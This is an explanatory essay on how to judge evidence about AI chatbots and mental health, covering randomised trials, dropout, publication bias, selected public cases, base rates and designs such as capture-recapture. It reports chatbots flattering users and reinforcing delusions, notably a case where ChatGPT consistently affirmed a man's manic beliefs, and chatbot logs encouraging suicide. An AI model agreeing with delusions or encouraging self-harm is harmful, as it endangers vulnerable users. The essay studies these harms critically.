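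The answers also depend on what counts as mental health advice. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, based on random samples of US households in early 2025, counted any advice or help that young people sought from AI when "sad, angry, or nervous", so asking for help after a bad day at school would count. In surveys listed by Bernaerts and colleagues, the share of people using chatbots for mental health support ranges from 5% of US students in early 2024 to 49% of American adults with a past or present mental health condition.

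The public is much less positive than the young users. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, more Americans thought chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than thought they help (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). But the survey asked adults in general about other people, and many respondents may know of such users only from the news. Neither survey measured whether anyone's health had improved.

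### Feeling helped and being better off

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to nine groups. People in eight of the groups spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a real problem with their health, career or relationships. The ninth group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

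By then, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Those who followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better, and their well-being had also improved more. The hobby group showed the same pattern. Many of them had also received advice, and those who followed it reported just as much benefit. A survey of users without this comparison would have looked like good evidence that the advice worked. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

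On average, discussing a problem with a chatbot had no lasting advantage over discussing a hobby with one. It left people feeling slightly worse immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Because everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, this result does not show that chatbots are useless for personal problems. A single session also can't show the effects of months of use.

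### What random assignment adds

People who join trials are often as unusual as people who post on forums, but random assignment can separate a chatbot's effect from other causes of improvement, which a collection of cases cannot do. Chance decides who gets the chatbot, so natural recovery, regression to the mean and motivation should affect both groups about equally. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the chatbot is the likely reason, at least for people like those in the trial.

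The results for Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, show why trials need a comparison group. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. In the results published in NEJM AI, these users' depression scores fell by 7.9 points over eight weeks, but scores also fell by 4.2 points among people on a waiting list. More than half of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without Therabot. The remaining difference is substantial, although people who know they are on a waiting list may be less inclined to report feeling better.

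A stricter test gives the comparison group something useful to do. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to either a chatbot app or a digital workbook with the same exercises. Over six weeks, people averaged 61 minutes on the app and 16 minutes on the workbook. Yet depression scores fell by 2.7 points in both groups, and anxiety scores fell by 2.5 points with the app and 3.1 with the workbook, with no significant difference between the groups. Since 16 minutes of reading is very little treatment, much of the improvement in both groups may have been natural recovery. McFadyen and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, partly because people on waiting lists usually improve less.

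### Who gets into a trial

McFadyen and colleagues screened 2,146 people from Prolific, a paid research website, and only 682 (32%) met the criteria. They excluded people who were already in therapy, drank heavily, had recently changed psychiatric medication, or said they were at risk of harming themselves or others. Excluding people at risk is a reasonable precaution, but their cases dominate the lawsuits and the news. A trial that excludes them can therefore find no serious harm even if the claims in the lawsuits are true.

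Volunteers also have to be willing to confide in a chatbot. CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that the Therabot researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Someone who distrusts chatbots would probably ignore those advertisements. In trials of a chatbot called Kai, the participants were university students with mild to moderate distress who received course credit, according to the ISRCTN registry entry *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion compared to traditional therapeutic approaches*.

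*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 977 students in which a chatbot reduced anxiety more than group therapy or a waiting list did. The advantage remained three months after the 12-week programme. This is better evidence of benefit than any number of testimonials, but it is weak evidence that a lonely man of 60 would benefit. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes*, so a replication by researchers without ties to the company would be valuable.

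The chatbots in trials are also unusual. The app that McFadyen and colleagues tested checks messages for signs of crisis and filters the language model's replies. Luettgau and colleagues used ordinary GPT-4o but added software that replaced potentially harmful answers before participants saw them. People who talk to ChatGPT at home may have different safeguards, and their conversations have no 20-minute limit.

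### Who stays to the end

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people drop out. Suppose researchers give 100 people a chatbot that has no effect and put another 100 on a waiting list. In each group, 50 people improve on their own. Many of those who don't improve blame the chatbot and quit, while people on the waiting list have less reason to drop out.

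| Invented trial | Chatbot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Improved, whole group | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| Improved and finished | 45 | 45 |
| Did not improve but finished | 25 | 45 |
| Total who finished | 70 | 90 |
| Improved, finishers only | 64% | 50% |

If the researchers analyse only the people who finished, a useless chatbot seems to raise the chance of improvement by 14 percentage points. The same chatbot would seem harmful if the people who quit were mainly those who had recovered.

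Researchers usually address this by analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, but this requires knowing how the dropouts are doing. If they can't reach the dropouts in the example, the true share who improved could be anywhere from 45% to 75% in the chatbot group and from 45% to 55% on the waiting list. The chatbot's effect could be anything from a 10-point harm to a 30-point benefit. Researchers can narrow this range with statistical methods, but only by making assumptions about the missing people.

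*GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot study with 45 Chinese university students, analysed only the 42 who finished. All three dropouts came from the two chatbot groups, not the group that used a website. They left for personal or scheduling reasons, and three people are too few to prove a pattern, but losing even one or two people from a group of 15 can noticeably change its average.

Larger trials can lose far more people. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* describes a Japanese trial of online therapy in which half of the people in the two therapy groups had dropped out by the first session. Most participants came from a research panel of people keen on digital treatments, so dropout might be even higher among ordinary patients. The trials by Luettgau and colleagues and by McFadyen and colleagues are more trustworthy in this respect. In McFadyen's trial,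 83% of each group completed the final survey.

Even a trial with good follow-up can reintroduce self-selection if researchers compare people by how much they used the chatbot. McFadyen and colleagues found that app users who chose to complete guided sessions improved more in daily functioning than people who made real use of the workbook. Symptoms also fell faster among people who spent more time on either tool, which the researchers took as a sign that the materials worked. But people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep doing exercises. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons are exploratory and can't establish cause.

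### How trials record harm

McFadyen and colleagues asked participants every week about any new physical or mental health problems, whether or not the app had caused them. About 37% of the app group reported at least one, compared with 38% of the workbook group. Without that comparison, the app group's figure would look alarming. The problems included infections, injuries and stress at work, and none met the criteria for a serious adverse event.

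A weekly question is a good way to detect problems that people notice, but it is likely to miss someone who is slowly becoming dependent on the app or who regards a new delusion as a discovery. Infections and work stress also make it harder to see a small increase in psychological harm. A trial of this size could easily miss a harm that affects one user in several thousand.

*Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* reviewed 20 studies and found that only three mentioned potential harms, and those three did so briefly. A study that reports no harm because nobody looked for any should not count as evidence of safety.

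### Which results get published

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials, which can reduce the role of chance, but it can include only the trials that researchers can find. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, meaning that the average chatbot user did better than roughly 62% of the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval, 0.004 to 0.59, only just excluded zero.

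Results also varied widely around the average. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new, similar setting could be anywhere from −0.85, a large harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. The trials covered very different problems, including depression, nervousness about speaking English and anxiety before surgery. Dropout differed between the groups by up to 34%, and the reviewers judged none of the 14 trials to be at low risk of bias.

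Zhang and colleagues also estimated that statistically significant results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to be included. If half of all trials had significant results, 78% of the trials a reader could find would have them. Correcting for this raised the average effect from 0.41 to 0.54 in the model they used for the correction, although we would expect it to lower the effect. Fourteen trials are probably too few for a reliable correction.

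Other meta-analyses also found mixed results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, published in November 2026, combined ten trials and found a small reduction in depression (0.40 standard deviations) but no significant effect on anxiety. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a similar benefit for depression in young people across all types of chatbot, but the result for generative chatbots was not statistically significant. It also found signs that some trials were missing.

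Some disappointing trials do get published. The makers of the app that McFadyen and colleagues tested had expected it to reduce symptoms more than the workbook, and they published the trial even though the app did not.

### Acted patients and graded answers

Much of the research on unsafe advice involves no real patients. In a randomised trial by the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues asked nearly 1,300 people to read detailed medical scenarios, identify the illness and decide what to do. Some used a language model, while a comparison group used whatever sources they normally would. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 35% of the time and did no better than the comparison group. Grading a chatbot's answers to test questions can therefore greatly overstate how much it will help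 someone who has to decide what to tell it and which suggestion to believe.

The trial could not show how often chatbots harm patients, because nobody in it had the illness they were asking about. Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that real patients care much more about the answer and probably start with their own knowledge and preconceptions. They may check a worrying reply more carefully than an actor would, or cling to a reassuring one.

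Reiter describes a study in which 100 real patients used a Google chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a session, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. This is encouraging, but if 1% of such sessions were bad enough to stop, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in 100. The patients were also about to see a doctor, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom at home.

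Even in real conversations, the share of unsafe answers doesn't measure how many people are harmed. Luettgau and colleagues found that 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies were potentially harmful. Because each person received many replies, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one harmful reply if the software had not replaced those it flagged. The researchers can't say how many of the 22 would have followed the bad advice or come to harm. At the follow-up, 6 to 8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, but this was about as common in the group that talked about hobbies.

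A chatbot can also harm users even when a low share of its answers are unsafe. For example, it might agree with a lonely user every night for six months, and each reply may pass a safety check even though the user ends up with no other friends.

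## What can be inferred from a selected set of cases

Lawsuits, news stories, forum posts, clinical notes and even trials all miss some users, but the cases they contain can still show that an outcome occurs, suggest how it comes about, set a minimum for how often it happens, and give researchers hypotheses to test. They are a poor guide to how common an outcome is, who is typically harmed, and whether chatbots do more harm than good.

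### What one case can establish

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually turned to it for advice on deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the US tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

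This case is enough to refute the claim that such delusions develop only in people with a known psychiatric history. It also suggests how they may develop, with a user moving from work to personal questions and the chatbot's constant agreement strengthening an idea that friends would have challenged. A company can test this by simulating a user who drifts from working on a thesis to a grand financial theory over several weeks, and measuring how often the chatbot objects.

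The case is weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the mania. Bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, so he might have had a first episode without the chatbot. Writing a thesis can also cause stress and lost sleep, and the intense chatbot use may itself have been an early symptom. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. That is fair, but how strongly depends on how often similar young men become manic without a chatbot.

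### Weighing a report with the process behind it

Bayesian reasoning gives a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. To compare two explanations, multiply the odds between them by the ratio of how probable each one makes the evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under A ÷ probability under B)

With selected cases, the evidence is not just that something happened, but that a particular process delivered a report of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The chance that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention:

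| How the speaker chose | Chance that the coin favours heads | Rough equivalent for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Picked three flips before looking, and reported them whatever they were | 89% | A trial that names its outcomes in advance |
| Reported three of the heads if there were at least three | 59% | A reporter who needs three striking stories |
| Reported every head | 6% | A complete register of cases |

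Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. A speaker flips it ten times and reports three heads. If the speaker picked which three flips to report in advance, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If the speaker was looking for three heads, the report is much less informative, because even a coin that favours tails produces at least three heads in ten flips about 70% of the time. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the report is strong evidence that the coin favours tails.

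A reporter looking for a few dramatic harms, or a company looking for a few grateful customers, would probably find them whether such outcomes were rare or common. But Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss evidence one dislikes. A chat log that shows a chatbot encouraging suicide is still evidence that the chatbot did so, even if a plaintiff's lawyer chose the log.

Readers can also learn from the point at which a one-sided search runs out of material. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky notes that when someone arguing for one side stops, listeners learn that there may be no more good arguments. Similarly, if a law firm advertised nationwide for people whom a chatbot had driven to a suicide attempt and found only three, that would be some evidence that such cases are rare. It would provide little evidence about slow harms that people don't recognise.

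### Five cases or five hundred

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot for a year and each serious harm has a 5% chance of becoming public. If 1 user in a million is seriously harmed, the expected number of public cases is five, and the chance of at least one is 99.3% (1 − e⁻⁵). If 1 in 10,000 is seriously harmed, the expected number is 500, and at least one public case is practically certain. Learning that a public case exists is therefore almost no help in telling a low rate from one a hundred times as high. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely would raise the probability of the higher one from 50% to 50.2%.

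The number of cases separates them very well, but only if the 5% is known:

| Rate of harm | Users harmed | Inclusion probability | Expected public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 |

Five public cases fit the first and last rows equally well, so they would not help someone with no prior view of the rate or the inclusion probability tell which of the two rates was right. Five hundred genuine cases would be more informative, because at a rate of 1 in a million only about 100 people come to harm, too few to produce 500 cases even with perfect coverage.

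A long list of true stories can mislead people who don't think about the number of users. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, opens with a list of real crimes by cardiologists. Alexander then admits that he chose the profession more or less at random, to illustrate what Alyssa Vance had called the "Chinese robber fallacy". If one in a thousand of China's more than a billion people is a robber, someone could cite a million true examples without showing that Chinese people rob more than anyone else. Alexander also asks readers who have heard many stories of police brutality whether they know how many officers the United States has. If they had assumed 100,000 and the true number were a million, their estimate of the rate would be ten times too high.

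With a billion chatbot users, a harm that struck 1 in a million each year would produce nearly three new cases a day. That is enough for newspapers to report new cases continually, so we can't infer from continual coverage whether the harm is common or rare. Even at that low rate the harm would matter, because 1,000 people would suffer it every year.

### The iceberg and attention readings

People draw opposite conclusions from the same public cases. Østergaard believes the 38 harmed patients in the Danish records are a small fraction of the total, because the search could find only what clinicians had written down. Others think media attention makes a rare problem look common.

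*Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (Masley, 2025) makes the second case with deliberately rough arithmetic. About a billion people used chatbots each week, and Masley estimated that 1 in 444 people worldwide is prone to religious delusions, which gives about 2.25 million vulnerable users. Masley then assumed, based on a news article, that 10,000 people believed chatbots were God. That is less than 0.5% of the vulnerable group, so it would not be surprising even if chatbots had no effect. Background rates of psychosis support part of this argument. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) estimated that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 270,000 of a billion users would develop one each year even if chatbots caused none of the cases.

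The weak point in Masley's argument is the figure of 10,000, which Masley took from the news and treated as the total, in effect setting the inclusion probability at 1. In a reply quoted in *LLM induced craziness and base rates*, an online discussion of Masley's post, a commenter objects that this number "basically assumes the conclusion". Chatbots could be reinforcing the delusions of all 2.25 million vulnerable users, most of whom would never appear in an article. The commenter expected the real number to be small, but pointed out that nobody knows it.

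The iceberg reading also requires that the hidden cases resemble the visible ones and that chatbots made them worse. The Danish researchers stress that their study does not show a direct causal link, according to Aarhus University. If many of the 38 patients would have deteriorated anyway, a large number of similar undetected cases would not mean that chatbots had caused a large amount of harm.

Masley notes that reports of spiritual delusions surged in April and May 2025, around the time ChatGPT's weekly users doubled. Doubling the users should double the cases, other things being equal. But in late April OpenAI also released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. More users, the more flattering model and more press interest could all have contributed to the surge, so its timing doesn't show what caused it.

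Clinicians' impressions can make a harm seem rarer or more common than it is. In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), a researcher calls psychosis with AI as the catalyst "very rare", after noting that people do not come to hospital saying that AI caused their illness. But people in the middle of a delusion would seldom say that even if it were true, so their silence is weak evidence that such cases are rare. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that clinicians in Tennessee searched their hospital's records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. Hospitals that had noticed no such increase had less reason to search, so the first hospital to publish a rate may well have a higher one than most.

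Both readings can be partly right. If 1,000 of 100 million users came to serious harm and 50 of their cases became public, 95% of the cases would be hidden, as the iceberg reading holds. But only 1 in 100,000 users would have been seriously harmed, and someone who read all 50 stories could easily overestimate the danger. The headline of Dolan's (2026) report on the Tennessee study, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, is consistent with this. Which reading fits better probably also depends on the harm. Publicity may exaggerate how common suicides linked to chatbots are, while most cases of growing dependence go unnoticed.

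The same is true of the dispute over whether AI psychosis is new. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) regard it as a familiar illness in a modern form, since people with psychosis have long believed that radio or television was sending them messages. But they add that chatbots, unlike books and films, converse, and may raise the risk by agreeing with a delusion. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor was asked whether chatbots create a new phenomenon or give existing tendencies a new outlet, and answered, "I think both can be true." Chancellor thinks AI can start the downward spiral but does not create the biological vulnerability.

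### Ranges instead of a single estimate

Someone who doesn't know the inclusion probability can still work out a range. Suppose there are 300 credible public cases in a year among 100 million users. After reading them, an expert thinks that the chatbot really did harm in somewhere between 30% and 90% of them, and that between 1% and 20% of such harms become public. These figures are invented, but the calculation would be the same with real ones:

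- lowest estimate: 300 × 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 450 people harmed
- highest estimate: 300 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 27,000 people harmed

The top of the range is 60 times the bottom, but the range still excludes a rate as low as 1 in a million or as high as 1 in 1,000. Learning more about the inclusion probability would be most useful, because uncertainty about it accounts for a factor of 20, while uncertainty about causation accounts for only a factor of three. If a safeguard would be justified even with 450 victims, a company doesn't need a better estimate before adopting it.

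The range is only as reliable as its limits. The economist Charles Manski, who did much to develop this approach, describes a trade-off in which stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible conclusions. Limits that need almost no assumptions tend to be too far apart to be useful. For suicides caused by chatbots, the minimum would be the number of verified cases, and the maximum would be all suicides, about 49,000 in the United States in 2023. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of 100.

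Alexander's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the rate of AI psychosis from a survey of 4,156 blog readers who did not know the survey's subject beforehand. Respondents were asked whether they or anyone close to them, meaning family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis, and they reported 77 cases. Assuming 150 people per respondent, that is about 1 in 8,000, which Alexander rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year.

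Of the 60 cases that seemed relevant and were clear enough to classify, 19 involved people with an earlier psychotic illness, 19 involved people with other major risk factors, and 16 involved people who had merely developed odd ideas. Only six involved people who had no known risk factors and seemed fully psychotic, so Alexander put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000. The two ends of this range therefore measure different things, and each is uncertain. With only six cases, chance alone could make the strict rate half or double the estimate.

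To check the method, Alexander also asked how many people close to the respondents were called Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers came close to the known rates. This supports the assumption of 150 people, but a delusion is much easier to hide than a name. If respondents knew about only one case in four, the broader rate would be about 1 in 2,000. A real effect could be hard to see in national statistics, because one extra case per 100,000 people would raise the number of new cases of psychotic disorders by less than 4%, using the background rate from Jongsma and colleagues.

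### When trends survive bias

A biased count can still show a trend correctly if the bias stays the same. But the bias in public cases has changed, because journalists, lawyers, relatives and clinicians have become more alert to chatbots.

Mengesha and colleagues used company data to estimate the trend in chatbots and self-harm, arguing that "stable sources of bias and uncertainty cancel out" in comparisons over time. They estimate that support-seeking conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

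They classify this trend as "Mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per conversation is falling. They give this classification a weight of 58.6%, against 9.8% for "Escalating" and 31.6% for "Unclassifiable". Their inputs and formulas give a probability of about 82% that harm per conversation fell and 14% that it rose, with changes of less than about 5% treated as flat. The weight for "Mitigating" is lower than 82% because their method then moves some of the weight to "Unclassifiable", as the evidence points in both directions.

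The exposure estimate depends heavily on OpenAI's finding that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every week of both years and to every company's chatbot, so the threefold rise in exposure comes entirely from growth in users. If the share had been 0.3% in 2024, there would have been 8 million support-seeking conversations that year, 4.8 million of them bad, and total harm would have fallen in 2025 instead of rising. The rate at which conversations went badly would be unchanged, because the share is a factor in both harm and exposure and cancels out. If the share changed during 2025, though, the average rate for that year would be different, because some months would carry more weight.

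The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's test results. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on the scores of successive models. If they had kept the share at 60%, they would have estimated 7.2 million bad conversations in 2025 and no fall in the rate.

The bias in these scores would cancel out in comparisons between models only if the tests exaggerated every model's failures by the same factor. There is little reason to expect this, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers and used the same written guides to teach its models and to track their performance. A model can therefore improve more on the tests than in ordinary use. For example, its failure rate might fall from 60% to 8% on the tests but only from 6% to 3% in everyday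 conversations.

OpenAI's clinicians found a smaller improvement. They judged that the October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, whereas a drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction. If the clinicians' figure applied from August onwards and the number of users grew steadily, the average for 2025 would be about 42% instead of 33%, with around 5 million bad conversations. The rate would still fall, but by much less. The clinicians also rated selected conversations, so their figure has some of the same problems.

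OpenAI also used a broader definition of a bad answer, counting any response that did not fully comply with its guidelines. That might include a kind and sensible reply that left out a crisis line. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to count only conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them.

Comparing annual totals hides changes within each year. According to Mengesha and colleagues, weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. If 60% of support-seeking conversations went badly at the start and 8% at the end, there would have been slightly fewer bad conversations in the final month than in the first, despite seven times as many users. On the same assumptions, the number would have risen almost fivefold by July 2025, then fallen sharply when the new models arrived. The annual totals show only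 an increase, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such reversals within a period.

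## Study designs that could estimate true rates

Estimates based on public cases depend on the probability that a case becomes public, which nobody knows. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing participants before knowing their outcomes, then measuring outcomes the same way for everyone. They also need to know how many outcomes to expect without the chatbot, which for suicide is a large number.

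### Observed and expected suicides

*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) provisionally counts 48,824 US suicides in 2024 and 48,789 in 2025. The age-adjusted suicide rate was 14.1 per 100,000 people in 2023 (Garnett and Zehner, 2025, *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*) and 13.7 in 2024 (KFF, *Suicide Deaths*). At a rate of about 14 per 100,000, there would be around 14,000 suicides a year among 100 million users with average risk, or about 270 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. If all 100 million used a chatbot every week, everyone who died would have used one in roughly the week before they died.

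Even a list of thousands of users who died by suicide would therefore not show that chatbots had caused an excess. A real excess could also go undetected, since 300 extra deaths would raise the expected yearly total of 14,000 by only 2%. Chance alone can move that total by about 230 in either direction, and other causes can move it further. The national total of suicides peaked at 49,476 in 2022, according to KFF, and was 652 lower two years later. It barely changed from 2024 to 2025, while chatbot use was growing, but this is little reassurance because chatbots could still have caused or prevented hundreds of deaths.

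The expected number of suicides also depends on users' sex and age. Men's suicide rate is nearly four times women's, and people aged 80 and over have the highest rate, according to CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*. If men's rate were exactly four times women's, a user base that was 60% male would have about 1,700 more expected suicides a year than one that was 50% male.

People who use chatbots for mental health support may also already be at higher risk of suicide. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, users of a mental health chatbot screened positive for suicide risk more often than patients in other outpatient settings, and most of those who screened positive were already receiving psychiatric care. Anyone who applied the national suicide rate to such a group would expect too few deaths and might blame the chatbot for the difference.

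### The same questions for every patient

Newspapers, courts and incident databases rely on passive surveillance, which means waiting for people to send in reports. Active surveillance means looking for cases in a defined population by a fixed procedure. For example, a chosen set of emergency departments and clinics could ask every patient the same questions about recent chatbot use, including whether it had helped. The count would then depend much less on which patients made staff think of AI.

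Part of the necessary system already exists in the United States, where emergency departments supply data on suspected suicide attempts. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues found in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* that these attempts accounted for a larger share of emergency visits among 12- to 17-year-olds than in any other age group. The overall share fell between 2021 and 2025, with the largest fall among adolescents. Some of these departments could add questions about chatbots.

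*AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* reports that two clinicians in Nigeria added questions about AI to their routine interviews with 28 patients between April and August 2025. Three patients said that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after chatbot conversations in which they felt rejected or dismissed. That is 11% of all 28 patients (the paper's figure of 25% counts only the 12 with AI-related stress), and with so few patients the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. Still, the patients described a kind of harm that gets little attention, since most public cases involve chatbots that agreed too much.

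Asking people treated after a suicide attempt whether they had used a chatbot would not show that chatbots caused any of the attempts, even if everyone answered accurately. Bernaerts and colleagues cite two surveys of about 1,800 American adults each, in which 24% and 35% had used a language model for mental health purposes. By those figures, 240 to 350 of every 1,000 people treated after an attempt would have used one for those purposes even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. The method also misses people who never reach a hospital and people who conceal their use.

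### Estimating hidden cases from overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have marks. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of cases and call the method capture-recapture. Suppose one list has 200 cases, another has 150, and 30 people are on both. The first list contains a fifth of the people on the second (30 of 150), so it probably contains about a fifth of all cases:

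estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists name 320 different people, so about 680 cases would be missing from both.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. Lawsuits and news stories break this assumption because reporters read court filings and lawyers read newspapers. Suppose the first list consists of lawsuits and the second of news stories, and reporters then write about 50 of the lawsuits they had missed:

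| | Separate lists | After reporters copy 50 lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | 200 | 200 |
| News stories | 150 | 200 |
| People on both lists | 30 | 80 |
| Different people known | 320 | 320 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 500 |

The estimate has halved, although nobody has discovered a new case or ruled out an old one. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call people "precaptured" when one source has passed them to another. The problem is serious for chatbots, because many news stories come from lawsuits and the Human Line Project refers people to both lawyers and reporters.

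Counts of killings by US police had a similar weakness. Government analysts had used only two lists, so they had to assume that the lists were independent, according to the *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* by HRDAG, a human rights group that specialises in estimating uncounted deaths. In its work on conflicts, HRDAG had usually found that a death on one list was more likely than average to be on another. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, explain that lists are more likely to include well-known victims and killings that happen in daylight, in cities or in front of witnesses. They used the overlap between lists in five other countries to adjust the US figure, and estimated that the government had missed about a quarter of the killings, according to HRDAG's *That Higher Count Of Police Killings* (2015).

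*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three lists, because a third makes it possible to check whether the other two are independent. But three lists may not be enough to produce a reliable estimate. Jones and colleagues examined lists of people in England with serious drug problems, taken from treatment services, arrests and probation. The lists included 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected the one with the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible. Only knowledge of how the services referred people to one another could help researchers choose between the models.

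For chatbots, researchers would do better to merge the lists that draw cases from one another and compare the result with a separate source, such as routine hospital screening. They should also estimate deaths and non-fatal cases separately. Lawsuits often concern people who died, while psychiatric clinics see living patients, so few people would be on both lists and a combined estimate would be too high. No version of the method can count harms that have no chance of appearing on any list.

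### Asking about friends and relatives

Surveys can also ask people about those they know. This reaches many people cheaply, including those who have died, are in hospital, or do not realise that their beliefs are delusions. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten survey used this method and gave a broad rate of AI psychosis of about 1 in 8,000. Alexander assumed that each reader had 100 close friends and 50 relatives and co-workers, so the answers covered 623,400 people. With 77 reported cases, chance alone could put the figure between about 1 in 6,500 and 1 in 10,000. Alexander treated this as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for about a year.

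The question about people called Michael was a good test of that assumption. The survey put their share at 1.2%, and the actual share of Americans is 1.3%. If readers had been thinking of only 75 people each, the estimate would have been about half the true share. The estimate for identical twins was 0.3%, below the actual 0.4%, perhaps because some people don't know that a colleague has a twin.

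Friends may be poor observers of delusions. Of the 90 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* written by someone other than the user, parents, siblings and children wrote 40, partners wrote 27, and friends wrote only eight. Most people have more friends than partners, so friends either notice less or feel less entitled to report it. If so, Alexander's 100 friends per reader add many people to the denominator but few cases, and the true rate is higher than 1 in 8,000. A survey limited to people's households would cover fewer people but probably miss fewer cases among them.

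Alexander notes that blog readers also use AI more than most people but are richer and better educated, so he could not tell whether this raises or lowers the estimate. He found no difference between Americans and others. A random sample of the public would be more representative, but the survey would still rely on friends' amateur diagnoses. It would also count benefits poorly, since a friend's breakdown is much easier to notice than a friend's better sleep.

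### Chat logs linked to health records

A cohort study follows a defined group over time. Researchers could enrol chatbot users before any harm has occurred, collect their conversations with consent, and link these to hospital and death records. The conversation logs would show how much people used the chatbot and the replies they received, and the records would show hospital admissions and deaths even among people who stopped answering surveys. Such a study could estimate rates per user and per hour of use, and show whether heavy use or symptoms came first.

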